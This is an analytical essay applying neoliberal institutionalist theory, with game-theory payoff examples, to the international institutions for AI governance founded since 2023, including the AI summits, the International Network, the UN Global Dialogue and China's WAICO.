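# Neoliberal institutionalism and AI: how international institutions could help states cooperate

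## What the theory claims and which AI institutions exist

Neoliberal institutionalism is a theory of international relations. It holds that states that care only about their own interests can cooperate without a world government forcing them to, when institutions make their agreements easier to reach and safer to keep. An institution in this sense is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, that shapes what states do and what they expect of each other. It may have a headquarters and staff, like the World Trade Organization, or it may be just a regular meeting with settled habits. The theory took shape in the United States around 1980, mostly from the study of trade, money and oil. The political scientist Robert Keohane gave it its standard form in *After Hegemony* (1984).

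Since 2023, governments have founded several institutions for artificial intelligence. Most look weak because they cannot order anyone to do anything. Institutionalists consider this normal for international bodies, which may still do the smaller jobs that make cooperation possible.

### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

Scholars of international relations use the word "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. Canada and the United States have long lived peacefully in anarchy, with no court or police force above them both. A firm that breaks a contract can expect a court to make it pay damages, but a government that breaks a treaty faces only what other governments choose to do about it.

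The prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to show why this should trouble states that would all gain from an agreement. In Keohane's version, a prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. Each gets thirty days if both keep quiet and a year if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets five years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

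In a hypothetical AI version of the dilemma, two states take the prisoners' place. Both build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and they agree to hold back each new model until they have tested it for dangerous abilities. A state defects if it breaks or evades the agreement to gain while the other side keeps it, here by skipping the tests and releasing early. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is A's.

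| | B keeps the agreement | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally labeled T, R, P and S. T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator, is 5. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0.

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by defecting. If A thinks B will comply with probability *p*, keeping the agreement is worth 3*p* to A, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *p*, however likely A thinks B is to comply. B reasons in the same way, so both end with 1 when both could have had 3. The numbers also meet the condition that R (3) exceeds the average of T and S (2.5), so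 the two states cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other. Keohane's own matrix uses 4, 3, 2 and 1, which rank the outcomes in the same order, and only the order matters in a single play.

The problem comes from the structure of the situation rather than from malice or stupidity, so changing the situation can remove it. Keohane imagines that the two prisoners belong to the Mafia and expect to die if they talk, so they keep quiet out of self-interest. In the AI example, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for any defection would have the same effect. Defecting would bring less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so keeping the agreement would be the better choice in both cases. States have no one to enforce such a penalty, but institutionalists claim that they have other, weaker ways to change the payoffs, including the prospect of meeting again.

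The dilemma does not fit every problem between states. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, give equal weight to situations in which nobody wants to cheat but the parties prefer different versions of the agreement. For example, two governments may both want a common test for dangerous models but disagree about whose test to use.

### What a regime is

Much of the early literature uses the word "regimes" for what later writers call institutions. The usual definition comes from Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), the introduction to a journal issue with articles by the main authors. It defines a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, stated or unstated, "around which actors' expectations converge in a given area of international relations".

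Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. In a regime for AI testing, one principle would be the belief that a dangerous model harms people across borders. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations, such as a duty to test models before release. Rules tell actors specifically what to do or not to do, and one might require a named test on every model above a given size. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing practices for making and carrying out collective choices, such as adopting new tests by consensus at a yearly meeting.

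Krasner uses these distinctions to classify change. States that alter the rules and procedures still have the same regime, but if they abandon the principles and norms, they have a different regime or none at all. A regime can also weaken when its parts become inconsistent or when practice departs from them. His example is the protection of diplomats. Governments that bug embassies or send spies under diplomatic cover weaken that regime, but because they act secretly, they don't challenge its norms. When groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they attacked the norms themselves. The distinction is useful for AI, where a body might keep all its meetings but change their purpose without announcing it.

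He also argues that regimes cannot matter where each state wants only to widen the gap between itself and the other, because then no outcome is better for both. The largest doubt about applying the theory to AI is probably how far the American and Chinese governments see AI as this kind of contest.

### The argument of *After Hegemony*

Keohane wrote when American economic dominance seemed to be fading. The United States had led in building the postwar regimes for trade and money, and many believed that such regimes needed a dominant power, a hegemon, to survive. Keohane asked whether states could keep cooperating without one.

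In his model, he adopted his opponents' premise that states are rational egoists, which judge outcomes only by their own welfare. If he had assumed that states were more generous, critics could have dismissed his conclusions as wishful thinking.

He then distinguished cooperation from harmony. Harmony exists when each government's policies happen to help the others even though it ignores their interests, so governments have nothing to arrange. Cooperation means that governments adjust their policies to each other's wishes, which they have reason to do only where those policies actually or potentially conflict. On this definition, disputes between governments are not evidence that cooperation has failed.

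Keohane argued that shared interests do not by themselves produce agreements, and he borrowed the explanation from economics. George Akerlof had shown in 1970 how a used-car market can fail. The seller knows whether the car is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers less than a good car is worth. Owners of good cars then decline to sell, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. Governments face the same problem with promises, because a state that fully intends to keep an agreement may be unable to prove it.

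The payoffs above give a rough measure of the loss. If a government means to keep the testing agreement and puts the chance that its partner will do so at *q*, signing is worth 3*q* to it and staying out is worth 1, so it signs only if *q* is above one third. If an honest partner cannot raise that estimate above one third, there is no agreement and both stay at 1. Transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing, can also prevent an agreement. Moving from 1 to 3 is worth 2 to each state, so a state will not sign if its transaction costs exceed 2. Keohane lists two further hazards. An agreement that protects its members against risk may lead them to take more of it, and some governments sign promises that they will be unable to keep once conditions worsen.

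### Coase's theorem turned around

Ronald Coase, however, had argued in 1960 that the parties to a problem of this sort can often settle it by bargaining, without a regulator. Keohane illustrates the point with a paint factory whose soot falls on a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. If the law makes the factory liable, the factory spends the $10,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry offers it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop the soot, and both are better off. The soot stops at the lower cost in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

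Sovereignty leaves each state free to impose side effects on its neighbours, but by this reasoning the neighbours can pay it to stop. A failure to agree would then suggest that they simply want incompatible things.

Keohane drew the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. Coase's result requires a legal framework that fixes liability, perfect information, and bargaining that costs nothing. World politics has none of these, so bargaining among states should often fail, even when their interests are compatible. Institutions can help supply the missing conditions by settling expectations about who owes what to whom, spreading information more evenly, and lowering the cost of reaching a deal.

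With three or more parties, bargaining without transaction costs may never end, because some of them can always break away to a better deal. Keohane therefore wants regimes to arrange transaction costs rather than abolish them, so that bargains become easier to make if they follow the rules and harder if they break them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade regime of the time, a government could still discriminate against a trading partner, but doing so made it a violator, and others could then justify retaliation.

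### Why states create institutions and keep them

Keohane argues that governments create regimes because they anticipate these benefits. He admits that explaining an institution by its effects is risky, because the institution may have arisen by accident and the scholar may read a purpose into it afterward. The explanation holds only if the founders foresaw what the institution would do. This warning matters for AI because a government may host a summit mainly to be seen hosting it.

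Once a regime exists, its members have reasons to obey it even when a particular rule hurts them. Keohane gives the example of a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers want protection from imports. Taken alone, a quota would benefit the government. But the government also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and because the regime links the two issues, breaking the rule on bolts would hurt that effort. The regime also gives other countries a standard for judging the government's record when they decide whether to deal with it again.

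Regimes are, for similar reasons, easier to keep than to create. The founders have already done the work of setting one up, officials know their counterparts, and governments share information. Members who dislike parts of the arrangement may still prefer it to starting over. On the question about hegemony, Keohane therefore argues that a dominant power may have been needed to build the postwar regimes, but that they can outlast its dominance.

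He makes only modest claims for the strength and virtue of international institutions. The United States broke the Bretton Woods monetary rules on its own in August 1971, after years of accepting limits under them. By the time he wrote, members had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. Powerful states can also pressure weaker ones before bargaining starts, as the United States did when it held down Britain's financial reserves during and after the Second World War. And a regime that suits its members may harm outsiders, as a cartel does. His evidence comes mainly from economic relations among rich market economies, most of them allies, so it may not carry over to a military and commercial rivalry over AI.

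### The name and the rival theories

The "liberal" in "neoliberal institutionalism" refers to an older tradition of thought about international cooperation, only parts of which Keohane adopted, and not to free-market economics. In *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*, Keohane (2002) disowned the "neoliberal" label because it confused the two. He denied any link between his theory and the "Washington Consensus", the programme that pressed developing countries to dismantle much of their market regulation, and preferred to be called an institutionalist.

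Realists hold that power and the fear of rivals govern what states do under anarchy, so institutions mostly reflect the interests of strong states. In John Mearsheimer's version, which Keohane and Martin set out to rebut, institutions have no independent effect. Constructivists object that shared ideas and practices shape what states want, so states' interests are not fixed in advance. This criticism is close to the "reflective" approach that Keohane (1988), in *International Institutions*, contrasted with his own.

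### The functions of institutions

Keohane and Martin write that institutions can provide information, reduce transaction costs, make commitments more credible, establish focal points and help reciprocity work. The following list adds the mechanisms from *After Hegemony* and relates them all to AI.

- **Lower transaction costs.** A standing forum saves governments from having to find partners and settle procedure afresh for every agreement.
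- **Focal points.** A focal point is a solution that parties converge on because each expects the others to choose it. A common definition of a dangerous capability could serve.
- **Shared knowledge of the technology.** Joint tests and scientific reports can give governments a common picture of what AI does.
- **Information about each other.** States also need to know what a rival can build and whether it keeps its promises.
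- **A longer shadow of the future.** This is the weight that expected later dealings carry in a decision taken now.
- **Reciprocity.** In its specific form, named parties exchange matched concessions, each conditional on the other. In its diffuse form, members contribute to a group under general rules and expect a rough balance over time.
- **Reputation for compliance.** This is what others believe, from past conduct, about whether an actor will keep its commitments.
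- **Credible commitments.** Cheap talk costs its maker nothing, whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would find too expensive to copy, and an institution may give states occasions to send one.

### The AI institutions

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Less than a year later, the search for a single body had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper instead predicted a regime complex like the one that already exists for climate change, in which several overlapping institutions govern one subject with no hierarchy among them.

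That is more or less what came about. The table gives each institution with the date of its founding act or first meeting.

| Institution | Date | Members | Legal force | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Bletchley, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments the host invites; 28 nations at Bletchley, China among them | None; voluntary declarations | Agree on joint statements and commission common work |
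| International Network (founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | November 2024; new name December 2025 | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | None | Develop and share methods for testing advanced AI |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Written by the G7 governments for organisations that develop advanced AI | None; voluntary | Guide developers in finding and reducing risks |
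| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | All UN member states | None | Discuss AI governance among all governments |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Same resolution, August 2025 | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | None; advisory | Summarise the scientific evidence each year |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal, July 2025 | Open to other states under the proposal | None in the proposal | Coordinate AI development and governance |
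| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature September 2024 | European and other states; the EU, UK and US were among the first signatories | Binding on parties once in force | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| US-China dialogue on AI | First meeting, Geneva, May 2024 | The two governments | None | Exchange views on AI risks |

The entries in the table are institutions in a broad sense of the word. The code of conduct is a text, the Network is a working group of technical bodies, and the US-China dialogue is little more than a channel for talks. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise counts informal groups such as the G7 alongside treaty bodies and formal organisations. It sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function. Most entries in the table fit the first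 three, which are building scientific consensus, building political consensus, and coordinating policy. The fourth is enforcing standards or restrictions, and no founding text in the table creates a body with power to enforce restrictions on developers.

Apart from the Council of Europe convention, none of these arrangements is legally binding. But Keohane did not think regimes mattered mainly for their legal status, which sovereign states can always override. He compared regimes to the unenforceable understandings that a few large firms in an industry use to limit competition with each other. These understandings work, when they do, because each firm knows roughly what the others will do next.

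Membership may matter more. China took part in the Bletchley summit, belongs to the UN dialogue and talks directly with the United States, but it is not in the Network, which does the technical work on testing. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the British government's AI Security Institute in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A regime complex allows this selective membership, which the Carnegie Endowment counts as an advantage because small groups can move quickly. It also lets a dissatisfied government turn to another forum or set up a rival one, and Carnegie expects this especially from the United States and China.

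## How standing forums lower the cost of reaching agreements

Keohane took the idea of transaction costs from the economics of the firm. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when an owner could hire out every task on the open market. He answered that using a market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A company replaces many of those contracts with one standing arrangement, under which employees follow instructions within agreed limits. International institutions can rarely instruct governments, but they can save governments some of the same work.

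A government that wants an agreement on testing AI models faces search costs in finding out which other governments are interested and which of their officials can negotiate, and bargaining costs in settling the terms. A forum without inspectors or penalties can lower both, but it can do little about the costs of monitoring and enforcement, which arise after signing.

### What a standing forum saves

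A fixed calendar removes much of the work of arranging talks. If ministers meet every July, a government with a proposal knows when the others will be in the room, and its officials have a deadline. Prepared texts shorten the bargaining. Officials circulate a draft weeks ahead with the disputed words in brackets, so ministers argue over a few phrases instead of writing the whole text. Familiarity also helps, since an official who has dealt with the same foreign colleague for three years can usually tell a firm refusal from an opening position.

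A standing forum already has rules on attendance, chairing and voting, so states do not have to negotiate them before discussing substance. The Paris talks on the Vietnam War had no such settled procedure, and in the winter of 1968–69 the negotiators spent weeks arguing about the shape of the table because the seating implied who counted as a party.

Most of these savings come only after states have borne the cost of setting up the forum. Suppose that founding one costs each member 1, on the scale where the testing agreement of the previous section is worth 2 to each state, and that the forum cuts each member's cost of negotiating an agreement from 0.8 to 0.2. Each agreement then saves a member 0.6, so it takes two agreements to recover the founding cost. Keohane therefore expected governments to build regimes where they foresee many agreements on connected matters, a condition he called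 high issue density. AI probably meets this condition, because testing, incident reports, technical standards and access to computing power involve many of the same officials and companies.

### Forty-five agreements or one

Standing forums seem to save the most negotiation when many states are involved, because one common text replaces a separate agreement between each pair. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten governments dealing with each other two at a time would need 45 agreements, and the 28 nations at Bletchley would have needed 378.

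In the ten-state case, each government would take part in nine negotiations. If each negotiation cost it 0.25, the total would be 2.25, more than the 2 it stands to gain, so no government would begin. Negotiating the common text could cost each government 1.5, six times as much as a bilateral deal, and still leave it better off by 0.5.

But this comparison counts documents and ignores how hard it is to get governments to consent to them. A bilateral text needs the consent of two governments, while the common text needs all ten. If each government has a 90 percent chance of accepting a given draft, independently of the others, a two-party draft succeeds 81 percent of the time, and about 36 of the 45 bilateral agreements would be reached. All ten governments would accept the common text only about 35 percent of the time. With 28 governments, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

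Real governments redraft after talks fail, and a standing forum can make it worthwhile to try again. If a round of talks has a 35 percent chance of producing an agreement worth 2 to each state, the round is worth about 0.7 to each before costs. That is too little to justify a special conference that costs each state 0.8, but enough to justify a round that costs 0.2 in an existing forum, and another round if the first fails.

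Unanimity also rewards holding out. If all ten must agree, the other nine can't get the 18 they stand to gain between them unless the tenth signs, so it can ask for a share in return. A two-thirds rule removes that power. On the same assumption, seven or more of the ten would accept the draft about 99 percent of the time. But a vote does not make an outvoted government carry out the decision, and in most forums it can leave. Negotiators therefore often weaken a text until everyone can accept it, or let governments sign individually.

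### The summits as negotiating machinery

The AI summits let governments sign declarations individually, and the series has no charter, permanent secretariat or rule on who may attend. The host government chooses the theme, invites the guests and leads the drafting of the declaration. The four meetings were held six, nine and twelve months apart, and each depended on a government volunteering to host it.

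Partnerships between hosts make up for some of this. South Korea held the Seoul summit jointly with Britain, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before holding its own. The summits have no secretariat, so much of their institutional memory comes from co-hosts' officials, who learn who their counterparts are and which wording caused trouble last time.

That memory is less useful when the theme changes from one summit to the next. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen international AI texts and bodies by membership, organisation and aims. On their scale from 0 to 2 for attention to closing the gap between rich and poor countries, Bletchley scored 0 and Seoul, six months later, scored 1. A wider theme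 gives more governments a reason to attend, but a negotiator who has been working on thresholds for testing may find that the next host wants to discuss investment.

The summit projects that continued after the host changed were mostly those that acquired their own staff. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report, whose secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, and the International Network grew out of a statement at the Seoul summit. Both projects continued as the summits' themes changed. The series has therefore been better at starting projects than at resuming negotiations over an unfinished text.

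### The United Nations, the G7 and the OECD

Other forums divide the work differently. The last column of the table gives scores for formal organisation from the study by Guey and colleagues, who gave one point each for a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, a fixed membership and voting rules. They scored the G7's and the OECD's texts on AI rather than the bodies themselves, and they scored WAICO before its founding agreement existed.

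| Forum | Who prepares the meetings | Permanent staff | Timing | How it settles a text | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host government, often with a partner | None | When a host volunteers | Each government decides whether to sign | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Two co-chairs, with UN officials | The UN's | Yearly, from July 2026 | The co-chairs write a summary | 3 |
| G7 | The year's presidency and the leaders' representatives | None | Yearly | Consensus of seven governments and the EU | 3 |
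| OECD | Committees of member governments | Yes, in Paris | All year | Consensus | 4 |
| WAICO | Council and Secretariat | Planned, in Shanghai | Yearly plenary | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | 1 |

The UN Global Dialogue does most to make search easier, because every member state has a seat and the General Assembly's resolution set the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Bargaining is also hardest there, because a text that needed the consent of all 193 members would stand almost no chance unless it required very little of them. The General Assembly avoided this problem by having each session end with a summary by the co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. This prevents deadlock, but it also means the meetings do not produce agreements. The law professor Magliveras (2026) notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to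 regulate AI.

The G7 has a much easier task because it involves few governments, and they know each other well. The leaders' personal representatives, or sherpas, negotiate through the year and hand their ministers a nearly finished text. The presidency rotates every January, so the G7 shares the summits' problem of changing hosts, but its membership and calendar are fixed. It also uses the OECD's secretariat for its Hiroshima code of conduct. Since 2025, companies that follow the code have been able to report on their practices through the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies.

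The OECD is the clearest example of how a standing forum makes later agreements easier. Its members adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024, after systems such as ChatGPT arrived. They did not have to create a forum, set new rules or search for partners. The trade-off is that China is not a member and the principles are not binding.

### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By August the membership list had grown to 37, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Of the 37, 16 are in Asia (where SESEC includes Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe.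 Neither India nor any G7 government is on the list.

WAICO will have two organs, a Council in which members make decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras explains that the Council must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3.) With 38 members, the number China's foreign ministry gave in November 2026, the quorum is 26 and 18 votes are enough, fewer than half of the membership. On paper, this rule lets WAICO make decisions despite holdouts, and the summits and the UN Dialogue have no equivalent.

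The agreement also shows how borrowing existing rules can reduce bargaining. Members of an international organisation can argue for years about who pays what. WAICO's founders based their scale of contributions on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling. One explanation, which none of the founders has confirmed, is that it lowered transaction costs. The signatories had already accepted their places on the postal scale, so the drafters didn't have to negotiate a new one.

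A year from proposal to signature is fast for a treaty. It went quickly partly because China did most of the preparation, leaving the other governments little search or drafting to do, and partly because the agreement requires little of them. It covers only civilian AI, and its tasks include training, joint research, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and coordinating policies and standards. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), relaying a state television report, described WAICO as a platform for exchange that would place no unnecessary restrictions on members' AI development. A government has little reason to refuse such an agreement, so in the arithmetic above its chance of accepting would be close to 100 percent, and getting ten or even thirty consents would not be very difficult. The speed is therefore weak evidence that WAICO could negotiate limits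 on AI as quickly.

It is also unclear whether the organisation has begun to work. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify. The low threshold allows an early start, but Magliveras warns that with three members and a quorum of two, the organisation would be close to a bilateral arrangement.

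### Rational design: who belongs and what the forum covers

The differences between these forums may be deliberate. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued that governments shape an institution to suit the problem they want it to solve. They compared institutions by membership, scope, centralisation of tasks, control over decisions and flexibility, and conjectured how each feature should vary with the difficulty of enforcement, disputes over dividing the gains, the number of parties and the uncertainty they face.

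They expected membership to be restricted where members would be tempted to cheat, because a small group can exclude those who do not contribute from the benefits. They expected the same where governments are unsure of each other's intentions, because a demanding entry condition deters the less committed. They expected a larger membership where governments mainly disagree over how to divide the gains, because more parties make more trades possible.

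A forum should cover more issues when its members are numerous and different, when they dispute how to divide the gains, or when agreements are hard to enforce. A government that would lose from a common rule on testing might accept it in return for access to computing power, but only if the same forum deals with both. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, instead recommends cooperating in specific domains without waiting for broad agreement on principles. The two views conflict only partly, because a narrow forum works well where there is little to divide, as when laboratories compare ways of measuring a model. When one side has to give something up, however, a narrow forum leaves the others with nothing to offer in return.

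The AI forums fit this framework fairly well. The International Network is small and deals with testing, which can involve sensitive methods that a government shares only with those it trusts. WAICO is open to every state and covers most civilian uses of AI, which suits training and technology-sharing, where an extra member does little harm. This fit is not evidence of the founders' motives, because a government that wanted only diplomatic credit from WAICO would also have opened it to every state.

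Guey and colleagues apply only part of the framework to WAICO. They adopt its attention to membership rules and use their five-point score to measure formal organisation. They do not code the problems that each body exists to solve, so their study describes the bodies' designs but does not test the framework's conjectures about what explains them. They place each body on a scale by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scores +2, the International Network −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. They conclude that, among bodies open to all states, only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine openness with a leaning towards sovereignty and development.

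That conclusion depends on where the threshold is set. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all states, has the top mark for development and scores +1, against +1.5 for China's 2023 initiative. The study places UNESCO "near the center", but with a slightly lower threshold, the recommendation would have filled the supposedly empty corner since 2021. The study also acknowledges that it has not yet formally checked whether other coders would reach the same scores.

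The study's predictions have been more accurate. In June 2026, before the signing, the study predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries, that its entry rules would not test political values, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies now joined to the OECD. The 37 states on the August list are mainly developing countries, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership. The agreement sets no political criteria, although the Council must approve each application. But the score of 1 out of 5 for formal organisation is already out of date, because WAICO now has a charter and voting rules, and the agreement provides for the rest.

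### Too many forums?

Each of these bodies may save its members effort, but having so many may waste it. A government that sends a team to five forums, at 0.2 each, has used 1, half of what the testing agreement is worth to it, before it knows which forum will produce an agreement. In July 2026 the UN Global Dialogue held its first session, the International Network met in Seoul and WAICO's founders gathered in Shanghai. Small foreign ministries, unlike large ones, can't staff all three meetings and have to choose among them.

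A deeper problem arises when several institutions make rules on the same issue, as Kal Raustiala and David Victor described in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), the article that introduced the term "regime complex". For much of the twentieth century, plant breeders could take seeds from other countries more or less freely. By the 1990s, world trade rules required states to protect breeders' rights over new plant varieties, while a convention on biodiversity recognised each state's sovereignty over the genetic material on its territory. The UN's food agency was negotiating a third set of rules, for crops. No body ranked above the others. Industrial countries pressed their claims in the trade forum, and developing countries preferred the forums for biodiversity and food. Raustiala and Victor called this forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution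 is most likely to give the answer one wants. Governments then had to reconcile inconsistent rules, and a single institution might have spared them that extra bargaining.

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), which Victor later wrote with Keohane, is the best-known defence of such arrangements. They argued that a loosely linked set of institutions can do better than a single comprehensive one when governments want different things and nobody knows which policies will work. Groups can go ahead on one issue without waiting for agreement on the rest, and they can change course without reopening a comprehensive treaty. But they also wanted the parts to be reasonably coherent with each other, and they accepted that a regime complex could decay into conflict.

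Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make a similar case for AI. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another path when one fails, and they see duplication among forums as natural experiments. They concede that forums with more varied members have less common ground. The internet comparison seems too generous to forums that merely duplicate others. Internet engineers built common protocols so that any network could pass data to any other, and AI forums have no equivalent. Duplication is also useful as an experiment only if somebody compares the results and closes the forums that failed.

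Western-led forums have made some of the adaptations that Keohane and Victor would hope for. The G7 gave the reporting on its AI code of conduct to the OECD, the OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, and a summit statement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In each case, governments used one institution to repair a weakness in another.

There are few links between those forums and WAICO. Kenya is the only government in both WAICO and the International Network. The UN could connect them, since it includes everyone and WAICO's agreement calls for convergence with UN work on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras suggests that WAICO may instead influence the UN,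 with rules written in WAICO becoming a starting point for UN talks.

So far this is only a mild form of forum shopping. Governments can choose between a body that focuses on safety testing and one that focuses on sharing technology, and joining WAICO does not stop them from working with anyone else. In the plant case, governments chose between conflicting rules on the same question. WAICO has not yet adopted any rules, but its agreement lists coordinating technical standards among its functions. If its Council approved a method for testing models that contradicted the International Network's guidance, a government that disliked the result of one test could rely on the other.

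## How shared definitions and thresholds become focal points

If WAICO and the International Network published rival methods for testing AI models, a government that mainly wanted to use the same method as everyone else would have to guess which one the others would pick. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such guesses in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station has no special merit as a meeting place, except that each person expects the other to think of it. Most of Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, whose trains arrive there, so the answer also depended on what they had in common.

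Suppose states A and B each choose between two equally good tests, X and Y. Each gets 3 if they choose the same test and 1 if they don't, the same payoffs as in the testing agreement from the earlier sections.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Nobody gains by cheating here, because if B uses X, A does best by using X too. But A cannot work out from the payoffs which test B will use. If A thinks B will use X with probability *p*, choosing X is worth 1 + 2*p* and choosing Y is worth 3 − 2*p*, so A chooses X whenever *p* is above one half. B reasons the same way. A small change in what they expect of each other can therefore decide which test they use. If a respected body recommends X, and each government knows that the other has read the recommendation, both will choose X even if the body has no power to enforce it.

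### Many agreements could work

Governments face a similar choice when they are tempted to cheat. So far the testing agreement has required both states to test every model, but it could instead let B release a share *x* of its models untested while A tests all of its own. A then averages 3(1 − *x*) and B averages 3 + 2*x*. If B may leave one model in four untested, A gets 2.25 and B gets 3.5, which is still more than the 1 each would get without an agreement. A gains from any such deal as long as *x* is below two thirds, and swapping the two states' roles gives a matching set of deals that favour A. If the two states expect to keep dealing with each other and care enough about the future, they can sustain any of these deals, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

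Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast applied the idea of focal points to institutions in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993). Showing that governments would benefit from cooperating does not explain which form of cooperation they will choose. And until they share an understanding of what their agreement requires, they can't tell cheating from an honest difference of interpretation. An institution may help most by singling out one agreement and then settling what it means in particular cases.

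Garrett and Weingast's example is the European Community's internal market. The member states wanted goods to cross borders freely, but national product rules stood in the way. They could have written a common rule for every product, let each country apply its own rules to imports, or accepted each other's rules. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur that West Germany kept out because it had less alcohol than German rules required. The Court held that Germany could not exclude a drink lawfully sold in France without a good reason, such as protecting health. The European Commission turned the ruling into a general principle, mutual recognition, which became central to the market programme of the mid-1980s. Garrett and Weingast argue that other principles might have worked as well, but the Court made this one prominent and could keep applying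 it to disputes that no treaty had foreseen.

### Krasner's reply: somebody gets the better deal

In the game above, neither state cares which test it uses, but Stephen Krasner objected that states usually do care. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he argued that scholars of regimes had concentrated on market failure, which knowledge and institutions can correct. In international communications, states had instead faced coordination problems, often with gains that were divided unequally. The article's subtitle, *Life on the Pareto Frontier*, refers to the set of agreements from which no state can do better unless another does worse, so states that have reached the frontier can only argue about which of those agreements to adopt.

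Suppose A's companies already use A's test and B's companies use B's, so that whoever has to switch bears most of the cost.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's test** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Either common test is better for both states than none, but each has a reason to hold out for its own. According to Krasner, a powerful state can decide the result by influencing who takes part, who moves first, or what the payoffs are. If A writes its test into law before the talks begin, B can only choose between A's test, worth 2, and no common test, worth 1, so it accepts A's test. A large home market has the same effect. If having no common test is worth 2.5 to A, A will never accept B's test, which is worth only 2. B knows this and gives way without any threat from A.

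Krasner's cases mostly fit this picture. Governments disagreed about basic principles in radio broadcasting and satellite observation of the earth, and the stronger ones did as they pleased. Institutions did develop for telecommunications and for dividing the radio spectrum, but they changed as new technology altered states' interests and power.

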